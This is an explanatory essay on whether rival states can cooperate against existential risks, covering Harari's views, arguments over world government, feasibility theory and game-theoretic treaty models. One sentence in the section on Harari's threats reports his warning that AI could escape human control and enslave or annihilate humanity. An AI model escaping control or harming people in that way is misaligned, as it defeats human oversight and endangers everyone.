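# Can humans cooperate globally on existential risks?

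## Harari's contrast between folly and wisdom, and the question it raises

An existential risk is a threat that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) are common candidates. No state can remove any of these risks alone, because a government that disarms or closes its own dangerous laboratories is still exposed to what other governments do. States therefore have to cooperate to avoid them, but many states are rivals, and their leaders and citizens often make bad decisions. Can they still cooperate well enough? The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, framed the question memorably in 2017.

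Harari drew the contrast in a public conversation in New York with Chris Anderson, the curator of TED, an organisation that stages and films talks. The film, TED's *Nationalism vs. globalism* (2017), appeared on 21 February, a month after Donald Trump became US president. A viewer asked how nationalism in the United States compared with nationalism between the two world wars. Harari thought the danger was far smaller than a century before, when Europeans were killing one another by the million. Anderson then asked whether people should worry about violence all the same. Harari replied that they should be neither hysterical nor complacent (transcript, TED 2017). He said that human decisions, not a divine miracle, had brought the world from 1917 to 2017, and that a few years of wrong decisions could take it back. As a historian he knew that "you should never underestimate human stupidity",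 which he ranked with human violence among the most powerful forces in history. He added that human wisdom was also a very powerful force, and that humans have both.

Taken alone, the remark is close to a truism. Harari offered no measure of either force and did not say which of them usually wins. Two other claims he made in the same conversation make it more specific. Anderson raised the view, common among technologists, that political leaders hardly matter because science and business determine the future. Harari replied that leaders have a very limited ability to do good and an unlimited ability to do harm. Reducing inequality is very difficult, he said, while starting a war is still easy. Near the end, he cited the avoidance of nuclear war as the best example of people rising to a challenge, then warned that the margin for error is very small because humanity might not get a second try.

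Harari later returned to this idea in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an Irish Times interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He said that people have to cooperate globally, but that he did not know whether they would. He added that peace takes many wise people, while one fool is sometimes enough to start a war.

A simple calculation shows how much this imbalance matters. Suppose that ten leaders can each start a catastrophic war, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, over one year and 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, over ten years. The numbers are invented, and real leaders do not decide independently, since each watches the others and fears their reply. Still, the calculation shows how wisdom can be common and yet insufficient when any one actor can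 cause a catastrophe, because the worst decision then matters more than the average one. Climate change is different because warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, and no single leader can cause it with one decision.

### Harari's threats and the strict meaning of "existential"

*Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020) is the text of Harari's speech to the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He named three existential threats: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He treated the first two as familiar and spent most of the speech on technology. He warned that automation might leave a large class of people with no economic value. A few countries that lead in AI might turn others into "data colonies", which they could control without soldiers because they would know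 the secrets of every politician, judge and journalist. Governments with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data might monitor and manipulate everyone all the time. He said that these were possibilities rather than prophecies.

Not all of this is existential in the strict sense, which covers extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment and inequality between countries are grave harms, but later generations could recover from them. A worldwide dictatorship with total surveillance might qualify if nobody could ever overthrow it. In 2020 Harari expressly set aside robots rebelling against humans. By 2024 he was warning that AI could escape human control within a few years and enslave or annihilate humanity, so his term "technological disruption" now covers a graver danger than it did at Davos.

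Ecological collapse is harder to classify, because researchers disagree about whether climate change, its best-known part, is existential in the strict sense. Skeptics accept that warming could kill very many people and make whole regions unliveable, but they expect enough people to survive elsewhere to rebuild. Researchers who consider it existential point to unlikely worst cases, in which feedbacks push warming far beyond the central projections, and to indirect routes, such as a war between nuclear-armed states over water or migration. The answer depends largely on whether a danger counts as existential when it works mainly by making another danger worse.

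The dispute over whether the worst case is extinction or a lesser catastrophe has limited bearing on the study of cooperation. Emissions mix in one atmosphere, so every country gains from any country's cuts in either case. Climate negotiations therefore provide good evidence of how states behave when they must share a burden, but weaker evidence of how they would behave if their governments believed survival was at stake.

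### Cooperation, governance and government

Right after the remark about stupidity, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked Harari why global governance should turn out more like Denmark than like Russia or Honduras. Haidt began with "global governance" and ended by asking what a "world government" would look like. According to TED's transcript, Harari answered that he did not know what it would look like or how to get there, but he thought a real ability to force through difficult decisions worldwide was more important than almost anything else. Both men treated several ideas as one, though the ideas differ considerably in how much they would require of states.

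Cooperation between states is less demanding than global governance or world government. Two or more governments adjust their conduct because each expects to gain, as when two rivals agree to scrap some of their missiles. Global governance means rules and institutions that bind or steer states worldwide, with or without a world government. At Davos, Harari illustrated this with the football World Cup, where France and Croatia compete fiercely but can play only because both accept the same rules. A world government is a single authority able to force states to obey. Harari also said there that globalism does not require one, only a commitment to some global rules.

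One World Trust's *Is Yuval Harari Really Against Global Democracy and Global Government?* quotes Harari as calling a single global government a bad idea. It objects that he has in mind a unitary state that would replace nations, whereas a federal authority could leave them in place and deal only with global matters. The objection is fair up to a point, but a federation that could compel its members on those matters would still be a world government in the sense used here, even with nearly two hundred national governments beneath it. It would also face much of the same resistance from states unwilling to give up final authority.

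### What "poor decision-making" can mean

"Stupidity" can refer to errors of judgement by individuals, errors by leaders and their advisers, or bad joint outcomes of choices that were sensible for each party. People often treat these as the same problem, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Suppose two rival states could each build an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human order and might malfunction and start a war nobody wanted. Voters in both countries have never seen such a weapon fail, think the danger is negligible, and reject any politician who proposes limits. These individuals misjudge the risk, and better information may correct them. Now suppose the voters are well informed, but officials in one country hide a failed test from the president, who approves the weapon believing it is safe. Educating the public would not fix this problem,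 because the government needs independent testing, a protected channel for dissent, and perhaps a rule that no one person can give approval.

Finally, suppose that nobody in either country is mistaken. Each government would rather that neither state had the weapon than that both had it. But each would most like to be the only one with it, and most fears being without it when its rival is armed. Each therefore does better by building the weapon, whatever the other does, so both build it and reach an outcome that both consider worse than mutual restraint. Wiser voters and franker advisers would not help. The two governments need an agreement that changes what each stands to gain by building, and a way to check that the other keeps it. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each actor does better by not contributing (here, by not showing restraint), though all do better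 if all contribute.

Harari's examples belong mostly to this last kind. At Davos he imagined governments that do not want killer robots or genetically engineered babies, but conclude that they must act first because they cannot trust their rivals to abstain. In his interview with The Irish Times, he imagined the European Union banning both, then soon being tempted to break its own ban as the United States builds the robots and China engineers the babies. None of this reasoning is stupid. Any folly comes earlier, in the failure to arrange matters so that what is sensible for each government is also good for everyone.

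Real cases mix errors of judgement with conflicts of interest. A government may misread its rival and race against an opponent who would have held back, so its error produces what looks like a conflict of interest. Leaders' errors are also not wholly their own. Harari told Anderson that no disaster is ever the fault of one leader, because other people put him in power and let him stay there. Still, the distinction limits what any piece of evidence can prove. An experiment in which people misjudge probabilities has little bearing on an arms race between well-informed governments, and a treaty that ends the race will not stop an officer from misreading a radar screen.

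### From human folly to war and bad information

Since 2017 Harari has said more about where the folly comes from and which threat to tackle first. In *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge in February 2024, he widened "nuclear war" to "global war" and said that preventing it was the key to dealing with ecological collapse and AI. He argued that a third world war could destroy civilisation directly, and that even if it did not, it would make people focus on fighting one another and use up the resources and goodwill needed to address the other dangers. He said without qualification that humanity could not prevent an ecological collapse or an AI catastrophe during such a war. He added that the war might already have begun with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, just as many people in 1939 and 1940 did not know that they were living through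 a world war.

His case that such a war is avoidable rested partly on state budgets. "Realist" scholars of international relations hold that states cannot escape an all-out competition for power. Harari replied that from the Roman Empire to the British Empire, military spending took more than half of the state budget, while in the early twenty-first century the worldwide average was about 7 per cent, against 10 per cent for health care. He argued that human choices had lowered the military share and could raise it again, as in Russia, where he put it at about 30 per cent. The comparison shows that states' priorities can change, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Modern states also spend on pensions, schools and hospitals that earlier ones hardly provided, so the military share can shrink while armies grow more destructive.

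Matthew Connelly, the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that a war might worsen some risks and reduce others. He had heard an estimate that a blockade of Taiwan alone could cost the world some 10 per cent of its output, and he said the last real progress on climate change had come during the COVID-19 pandemic, when economic activity fell. But he expected a global conflict to speed up military AI. Harari granted that the threats sometimes run counter to each other. Connelly's example weakens the claim that war makes every risk worse, but it hardly affects the claim about cooperation, because emissions that fall when factories close are not the result of an agreement and rise again when the factories reopen. Harari's absolute "no" makes more sense as a judgement about world war than about rivalry in general, since the United States and the Soviet Union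 made agreements with each other during the Cold War.

The lecture left open why people choose so badly. In *Nexus*, a history of information networks that came out later in 2024, Harari rejects the traditional answer, which blames character. In the Greek myth, Phaethon insists on driving the chariot of the sun and nearly burns the earth. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom that he cannot stop. Both stories suggest that flawed individuals misuse power. Harari instead sees a network problem, and more specifically an information problem. He argues that power never comes from one individual but from cooperation among large numbers of people, who are held together by information. Fictions often unite people better than the truth does, so large networks tend to spread them, and people who receive bad information are likely to decide badly however wise and kind they are.

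*We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, The Singju Post's transcript of an interview about the book, illustrates the mechanism with the atom bomb. Physicists must get the physics right, or the bomb will not explode. But the project also needs miners, engineers and builders, and farmers to feed them all. A religious or political story can inspire millions of people to work together in a way that an equation does not, so the people who are good at telling such stories give orders to the people who know the facts.

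Harari's claim in the same interview that the problem lies in our information and not in our nature is too neat. If fictions bind people more easily than truths do, that is a fact about human psychology, and Harari concedes in *Nexus* that modern people are as susceptible to fantasy and delusion as their ancestors were. He also still uses the older language of folly and wisdom. When Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, asked him how the most intelligent being on Earth had come to destroy its own home, he answered that humans are also the most absurd of beings, unable to turn intelligence into wisdom. The useful part of the argument in *Nexus* still holds. Decent and intelligent people can do terrible things together, so improving individuals one at a time will not be enough.

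Bad information can explain why voters ignore a danger and why leaders act on false reports. It explains much less about why the two governments in the weapons example build weapons, since both are well informed. Accurate information would help them only if they already had an agreement and each could use the information to see that the other was keeping it.

In a Big Think video, Harari recommends an "information diet" for individuals, but his main remedy is institutions with strong self-correcting mechanisms, meaning ways to find and fix their own mistakes. His main example is elections, in which voters try one party and, if its policies fail, try another. This works because the country is still there to hold the next vote. Given the small margin for error that he described in 2017, some mistakes would have to be prevented instead. Elections also correct only one government at a time, and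 no comparable mechanism exists for a mistake that all governments make together.

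## Is global governance necessary, and does that make it possible?

Harari's remedy for problems beyond the reach of any one government was an authority above them all, and in 2017 he illustrated the need for one with early China. Many tribes lived along the Yellow River, he told TED's audience, and all of them suffered floods and droughts, but each controlled only a short stretch of the river and could do little about them. Eventually the tribes merged into a nation that could bring hundreds of thousands of people together to build dams and canals. All nations now live beside the same "cyber river", he said, and none of them can regulate it alone. His argument runs as follows:

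1. The gravest threats are global.
2. No nation can remove a global threat alone.
3. Where a problem requires states to share losses, as climate change does, they will not restrain themselves unless an authority stands over them.
4. Humanity therefore needs an authority that can force through difficult decisions worldwide.

Harari admitted that nobody has a model for such an authority. He saw no reason to expect a democracy, and thought the result might look more like ancient China than modern Denmark. His Yellow River example gives that guess some support. He described the merging of the tribes only as long and complicated, but the kingdom of Qin completed the first unification of China in 221 BC by conquering its rivals. Uniting nuclear-armed states by conquest would risk the disaster that the union is supposed to prevent. So although the example illustrates why neighbours might need a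 common authority, it offers little guidance on how today's states could create one.

### From "needed" to "possible"

Harari's premises could all be true even if the authority is impossible to establish, just as a patient may need a drug that nobody has discovered. Humanity would then be unable to remove these threats. Harari did not claim otherwise, and said he did not know how to get there. His premises do not show that governments will build the authority once the danger is plain enough, though that is easy to assume.

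Rival states need a common authority because they do not trust one another, but they might fail to create one for the same reason. This is an old puzzle about the origin of states. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a common power because life without one is so dangerous. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) points out that Hobbes was defending obedience to a state that already existed. The argument applies less easily to people who have no state. All of them would be safer under a common power, but anyone who disarms first is at the mercy of those who have not. The collective action problem from the weapons example therefore also applies to creating the authority meant to solve it.

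The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that world government needed a community as well as trust. The idea of world government had gained a wide following in the United States after Hiroshima, and he attacked it in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. In his essay *World Community and World Government*, which the magazine *Providence* put online in 2021, he argued that groups behave even more selfishly than individuals. He also argued that governments can improve a community but cannot create one, and that the world has only the minimal beginnings of one. Within a country, the losers of a vote on taxes usually pay because they accept the winners as fellow citizens. A world authority that ordered Americans or Indians to close power stations could not rely on that feeling. Niebuhr did not want people to give up, but he wanted them to extend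 the bases of community first.

Harari's remarks to TED offer a partial reply to Niebuhr. He said that nations are themselves communities of strangers held together by stories, and that people can be loyal to a family, a town and a country at once. He saw no reason they could not also be loyal to humankind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human nature rules out a world community. But Niebuhr's claim was about which comes first, and if he was right, the wider loyalty has to exist before the government can.

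Wendt accepts that order and argues that the loyalty will come. He first draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney to argue that the destructiveness of weapons determines how large a state must be to protect its people. Artillery helped strong states absorb weak ones, and nuclear missiles can now destroy any state in a single attack. Wendt concedes that this is not enough, because nuclear powers may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. He therefore adds a second force, from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to recognise them as having rights, and many will risk their lives for it. As long as a powerful state can withdraw its recognition at will, nobody's rights are secure, so the struggle for recognition continues until a common authority can enforce them.

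Wendt divides the process into five stages. At first states treat one another as enemies with no rights. Next they recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. They then give up war as a way of settling disputes, and later promise to defend one another against attack. Finally they hand over the right to use force. The result could leave national armies and local politics in place, and Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify. He guesses it will take 100 to 200 years, though he says the theory doesn't depend on the date. The great powers have the least to gain, and he expects them to yield only as small states and armed groups acquire weapons that threaten them.

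Few scholars follow Wendt this far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, in its 2007 version, called him somewhat of an outlier and found practically nobody else in the debate who endorsed a centralised world government with powers of coercion. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) objects mainly that his theory neglects human choices while also relying on them. His theory also assumes that somebody survives, which is a problem when applying it to existential risk. He compares his kind of explanation to the growth of an embryo, which inevitably becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it, and he allows for setbacks, including great wars, because he expects later progress to outweigh them. But the spread of destructive weapons, which in his theory pushes the great powers towards a world state, is also one of the most likely ways for the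 process to end early.

### Feasible for whom?

If a world authority is neither inevitable nor impossible, how feasible is it? In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith say that, roughly, a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Their first test is yes-or-no and excludes only what violates a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature. Their second test is a matter of degree and considers soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions, culture and other people's attitudes, which make success less likely but not impossible.

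Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states the tests formally. An outcome O is feasible in the first sense if some agent has an available action A that gives it some chance of occurring, so that P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the best action available to any agent. A world authority passes the first test, as almost every political scheme does. The second test is more informative, but its result depends on the agent. Lawford-Smith counts other people's reluctance as a constraint on what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by refusing to try. She writes that it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in while he forbids it.

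Lawford-Smith also requires that the agent be a person or an organised group. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard before the grapes rot, but the same number of unconnected people may be unable to, because they have no way of making decisions as a group. Humanity has no such procedure either, which is awkward for the common remark that it could solve its problems if it tried. The United States, China and Russia can each decide to act, but each faces the reluctance of the others, and a small country faces the reluctance of all three. Lawford-Smith therefore does not call global carbon neutrality feasible merely because it is possible.

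*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that a test which assumes agents try will miss whatever stops them from trying. A president who would lose office by accepting foreign inspectors, for example, may never make the attempt. Such obstacles matter here because the third premise is about why states do not restrain themselves. Feasibility should depend on whether real leaders, with their actual voters and rivals, could take some path from the present with a reasonable chance of success. Nobody has described such a path to a world government, though one could become available. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, repeats Lawford-Smith's example of a person who cannot speak Portuguese today but could after taking lessons. Governments could likewise become able to cooperate in ways they cannot now by building trust or methods of inspection.

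Global governance may be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. Lawford-Smith argues that an unlikely outcome may be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, and that only impossible outcomes never are. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) estimates what is at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, 100 trillion people will live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He calls these numbers guesses, but if they are even roughly right, a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal.

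The same reasoning can count against an attempt. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, notes that actions that are each feasible alone may not be feasible together, because they draw on the same resources. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is 10 per cent. A campaign for world government has a 1 per cent chance of success and would cut the risk to 1 per cent, so on average it removes 0.09 percentage points. A set of ordinary treaties would cut the risk only to 8 per cent, but it has a 50 per cent chance of success, so on average it removes 1 percentage point, about eleven times as much. If diplomats can do both, they should. If the campaign uses up the diplomats and goodwill the treaties need, or frightens governments away from them, its larger potential benefit is no reason to prefer it. An attempt that could itself cause a catastrophe has to meet an even higher standard.

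### Do global threats need a global authority?

Jonathan Haidt's question about Denmark and Honduras contained two objections. First, he doubted that global governance would turn out like Denmark's, citing Transparency International's map of corruption, which he described as a vast sea of red, the colour for corrupt institutions. Harari largely granted this point when he gave up on Denmark. Second, Haidt questioned whether global governance is necessary, since national governments had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by a treaty among themselves. This one case refutes the claim that states never restrain themselves without an authority over them. Harari can still say that some threats are harder than CFCs, but then he has to show which ones, and the third premise no longer covers global threats in general.

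The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied a similar claim at a smaller scale for much of her career. Many economists had assumed that villagers who share a fishery or pasture will ruin it unless the state takes control or divides it into private property. Ostrom collected cases in which users had made their own rules, watched one another and punished cheats, sometimes for centuries, and others in which they had failed. She later applied the lesson to climate change, arguing that cities, regions, firms and states don't need to wait for one global agreement. Many overlapping authorities can act at the same time, try different policies and copy what works. Some benefits of acting are local, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, so many of these authorities and firms have their own reasons to start.

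Her approach suits climate change, since any city's cuts help whatever the rest do. It is much less reassuring when a single actor can cause the disaster. If ninety-nine countries supervise their laboratories well and one does not, a lethal engineered virus can still escape from that one and spread to them all. Overlapping authorities may spread good practice, but they have no way to deal with a determined holdout.

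In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and so far nobody has drawn one. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials, because a few people among billions would have used them and cities could not have survived. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and no one can reliably prevent harmful acts by states.

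On this account, the need for an authority depends on the technology. If individuals can cause the disaster, every country needs very effective policing, and global governance matters chiefly because a single country without it endangers the rest. If the danger comes from states, for instance because a new weapon rewards striking first, policing within borders will not help, and only some power over states may be enough. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that such technologies exist and that milder measures would fail against them. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained in a comment that it treats Bostrom as an advocate of measures he merely analyses. The essay's author had pointed out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could let people survive a biological attack without mass surveillance to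 prevent it, and the reader agreed that there are many possible solutions.

### The arithmetic of standing risk

The usual argument for haste applies the calculation about the ten leaders to humanity over many years. If each year has an independent chance r of an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n.

| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
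|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

A yearly risk that looks tolerable will almost certainly end humanity eventually if it never falls. At 1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 years and a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200, the range Wendt allows for a world state to form. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is unlikely to stay constant because it changes with weapons, leaders and relations between states. If there is a standing risk of this size, the table is good evidence that people should reduce it soon and keep it low.

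Cutting an annual risk of 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of surviving a century from 37 to 90 per cent. This is true whether the cut comes from a world government, a treaty between two rivals or better warning systems, so the calculation is not evidence for any one of them. The route also matters, because a reform may raise the risk before lowering it. Suppose a struggle to create a world government raises the risk to 3 per cent a year for twenty years, then lowers it to 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving the century is about 50 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent under a modest treaty that immediately halves the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Over two centuries the world government does better, at about 45 per cent to the treaty's 37. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how two people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to aim for the largest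 reform or the quickest.

### The danger of the remedy

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states as the way to lasting peace, but he stopped short of endorsing a world state. Wendt attributes three doubts to him: that nobody could enforce political authority across the globe, that states would not give up their sovereignty, and that a world state would be despotic. Modern technology has largely removed the first doubt, which makes the third more serious.

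*The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), treats despotism as a global risk. In an excerpt he posted on Econlib (2008), an economics website, Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also warned that turning to world government to handle other catastrophes may lead to a worse one.

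Caplan argues, as he had on Econlib in 2005, that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next generation of leaders still believes in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals, and the exposure weakens their faith. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could avoid that exposure without falling behind. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes a broader objection that applies to any world government, however mild: people harmed by its policies could not move away.

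Wendt replies to Kant that a despotic world state would not last, because subjects who lack equal recognition will go on struggling for it. He adds that sovereign states already kill foreigners without answering to them, which he regards as a form of despotism. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, similarly argues that both government and anarchy carry risks. Wendt's second point is stronger than his first. He concedes that unequal political orders have survived for long periods, and his confidence that they eventually fall is based on a past in which no ruler governed everyone or could watch everyone. Caplan worries that a future ruler might do both.

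One objection to world government is that it could become a permanent tyranny. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy guessed that the probability of global totalitarianism in the first century or two of a world government would be far below 50 per cent, but thought the consequences bad enough to give anyone pause. Supporters of world government can hardly dismiss this risk as too unlikely, since they ask people to take small chances of extinction seriously for the same reason. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats lasting tyranny as a global problem in its own right.

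The danger is much greater with some institutions than with others. Inspectors who count missiles, or a council that approves certain experiments, would leave nearly two hundred governments in place, along with their armies, borders and mutual distrust. Caplan's mechanism requires all of these to disappear, so it applies to world government but hardly at all to limited forms of global governance. But Bostrom thought limited forms inadequate for some black-ball technologies, and controlling those would require the same powers of surveillance and enforcement that a tyrant would want.

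### Waiting for a catastrophe

Late in the conversation, a viewer asked Harari how people could get governments to give up power, and whether it would take a war. He replied that, according to "some people", only a catastrophe can shake humankind enough to open the way to real global governance. In their view, people will not have the motivation beforehand, but they should lay the foundations now so that they can react quickly when disaster strikes.

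History gives the view some support. Wendt notes that states tried to build systems of collective security after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and he credits the memory of the two world wars with helping to unite Europe. He suggests that a regional nuclear war might do the same for the world. But the League of Nations, founded by the victors of the First World War, did not prevent the Second. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed within a year or so of Hiroshima. A shock can create a chance to cooperate that states fail to take, and it can also leave survivors more afraid of one another than before.

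For existential risks, the view also requires a first catastrophe terrible enough to change what governments want but small enough to leave them able to act, and nobody can ensure that. If the first catastrophe caused extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. The view's advice to prepare is sounder than its prediction. Draft treaties, trained inspectors and tested ways of checking compliance cost little in an ordinary year, and governments could use them just as well after a change of leaders or a narrow escape as after a war.

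## When states have reason to cooperate: what game theory shows

A treaty drafted in a calm year is useful only if governments later have reason to sign and keep it. According to TED's transcript, Harari told Jonathan Haidt that trade is a "win-win situation", in which both sides benefit and national governments can reach an agreement by themselves. He said climate change is a "lose-lose" situation, which is much harder to settle without a real authority above the states.

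Whether averting a shared disaster counts as win-win depends on what it is compared with. A government that closes coal plants gives something up compared with today, and its voters notice. But compared with the disaster that may follow if nobody acts, every country can gain, and for an existential risk the gain could hardly be larger.

States are also tempted to cheat on trade, because each does best when it taxes its partner's goods while its own goods enter the partner's market freely. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg therefore treat trade as a set of separate two-country dilemmas. Ten countries form 45 pairs. If India raises its tariff on Brazilian goods, Brazil can raise its tariff on Indian goods and leave the other eight countries alone. Brazil can't respond this way when India breaks a climate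 promise, because burning more coal would harm every country, including Brazil.

A stable climate is a global public good, meaning it benefits every country and none can be excluded. A country can therefore free ride, enjoying the benefit of others' contributions without contributing itself. Harari's contrast is about enforcement, since states can shut a cheat out of the benefits of trade but not out of those of a safer world.

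### Four kinds of global task

How much free riding matters depends on whose effort decides the result. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes several kinds of global public good on this basis.

One country, or a small group of countries, can supply some goods for everyone. Barrett calls these single best efforts, and deflecting an asteroid is an obvious existential example. A state with the right rockets would gain far more from saving itself than it would spend, even if no other state paid. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, notes that states may still supply too little of such goods, because leaders would rather have another capable country pay.

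With a weakest-link good, the result depends on the country that does the least. For example, the world cannot eradicate polio while the virus still circulates in even one failed state. Similarly, an engineered virus that escapes from one careless country could pose an existential risk to everyone. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safety in poor ones.

Limiting climate change depends on the combined efforts of all countries. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference, so an agreement can succeed without them. But every country can make a similar excuse for not cutting emissions, since most of the benefit of its cuts goes to others.

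Finally, some goods, such as a ban on biological weapons, require mutual restraint, which the book describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". As in the weakest-link case, one violator may be enough to cause the disaster. But here countries are also tempted to cheat, because secretly building a banned weapon may give them an advantage over their rivals, whereas they gain nothing by failing to vaccinate their children.

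Anomaly thinks Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far when he applies it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. He argues that the idea is useful because it picks out results that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views, and many people see nothing wrong with these technologies. Avoiding extinction is clearly such a result, but a ban on a particular technology may not be, because governments that all dread extinction can still disagree about whether the technology would cause it.

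### A treaty among ten states

An invented example shows how far a treaty can overcome free riding. Ten identical states each choose whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But whatever the others do, a state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gains only 1 in return, so it is 2.5 worse off than if it had not. If each state decides alone, none restrains itself and all get 0.

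No outside authority can force these states to keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must lose more by leaving than it gains. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes the usual model in three stages. First, states choose whether to join. Then the members jointly choose what is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), solve a simple version by working backwards from the last stage. For the ten states, the reasoning is as follows.

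1. Outsiders do not restrain, since restraint costs each of them 2.5.
2. Members restrain only if there are at least four of them. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would do better to give up.
3. With four members, each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and each of the six outsiders gets 4.
4. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop restraining and everyone gets 0. The state that left has exchanged 0.5 for 0, so it is better off staying.
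5. If a fifth state joins, it gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Outside, it gets 4, so it does not join.

The treaty therefore has four members, each of which would rather be one of the six states outside it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. Members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, but doing less also hurts the remaining members.

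Adding states does not make the treaty larger. With two hundred states it would still have four members, because its size is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state. Barrett and Dannenberg use figures for which that ratio is 2.5, so their treaty has three members however many countries there are. By the same rule, raising the cost in the ten-state example can, oddly, make the treaty larger.

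| Cost of restraint | Treaty members | Total gain if all ten restrain | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the model, all ten states join the treaty only when cooperation would gain them little. When they could gain most, the treaty achieves a fifth of the possible gain. A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that a treaty achieves much, since states will readily sign an agreement that requires little of them.

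Governments can improve on this by changing the payoffs. Suppose each treaty member imposes a tariff that costs every outsider 0.5. An outsider facing six members loses 3, which is more than the 2.5 it would lose by joining and restraining itself, so it joins. With four members, the tariffs cost it 2, so it stays out. The treaty has a tipping point, beyond which the remaining states choose to join. Negotiators can therefore specify that the treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it. The treaty that protects the ozone layer used a trade ban in this way.

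The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a similar "climate club", and in 2018 the French president Emmanuel Macron called for no new trade agreements with countries that do not respect the Paris Agreement on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders will not retaliate with tariffs of their own. If they do, members suffer too, and the club may fail or never form.

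### When the disaster has a known threshold

In the model so far, the benefits of restraint have grown steadily with each state that takes part. But many feared disasters strike only if joint effort falls below some threshold. Suppose such a disaster would reduce each of the ten states' payoffs by 40, and everyone knows it will happen unless all ten restrain themselves. A state that leaves while the other nine remain now gets 9 − 40 = −31, compared with 6.5 if it stays. No state gains by leaving, so the threat of disaster can hold all ten to the treaty, much as courts and police enforce agreements within a country.

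The states still have to coordinate, because the outcome in which none restrains itself is also stable. Each state then gets −40, and a state that restrained itself alone would get −42.5. A treaty that takes effect only when all ten have ratified it removes the risk of going first. Barrett thinks governments are good at this kind of coordination, and groups in laboratory tests usually succeed too if they can talk beforehand. Some international standards need even less enforcement. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a talk by Barrett about his book, gives international time as an example. Once other countries have adopted a common system, few gain much by keeping a different one.

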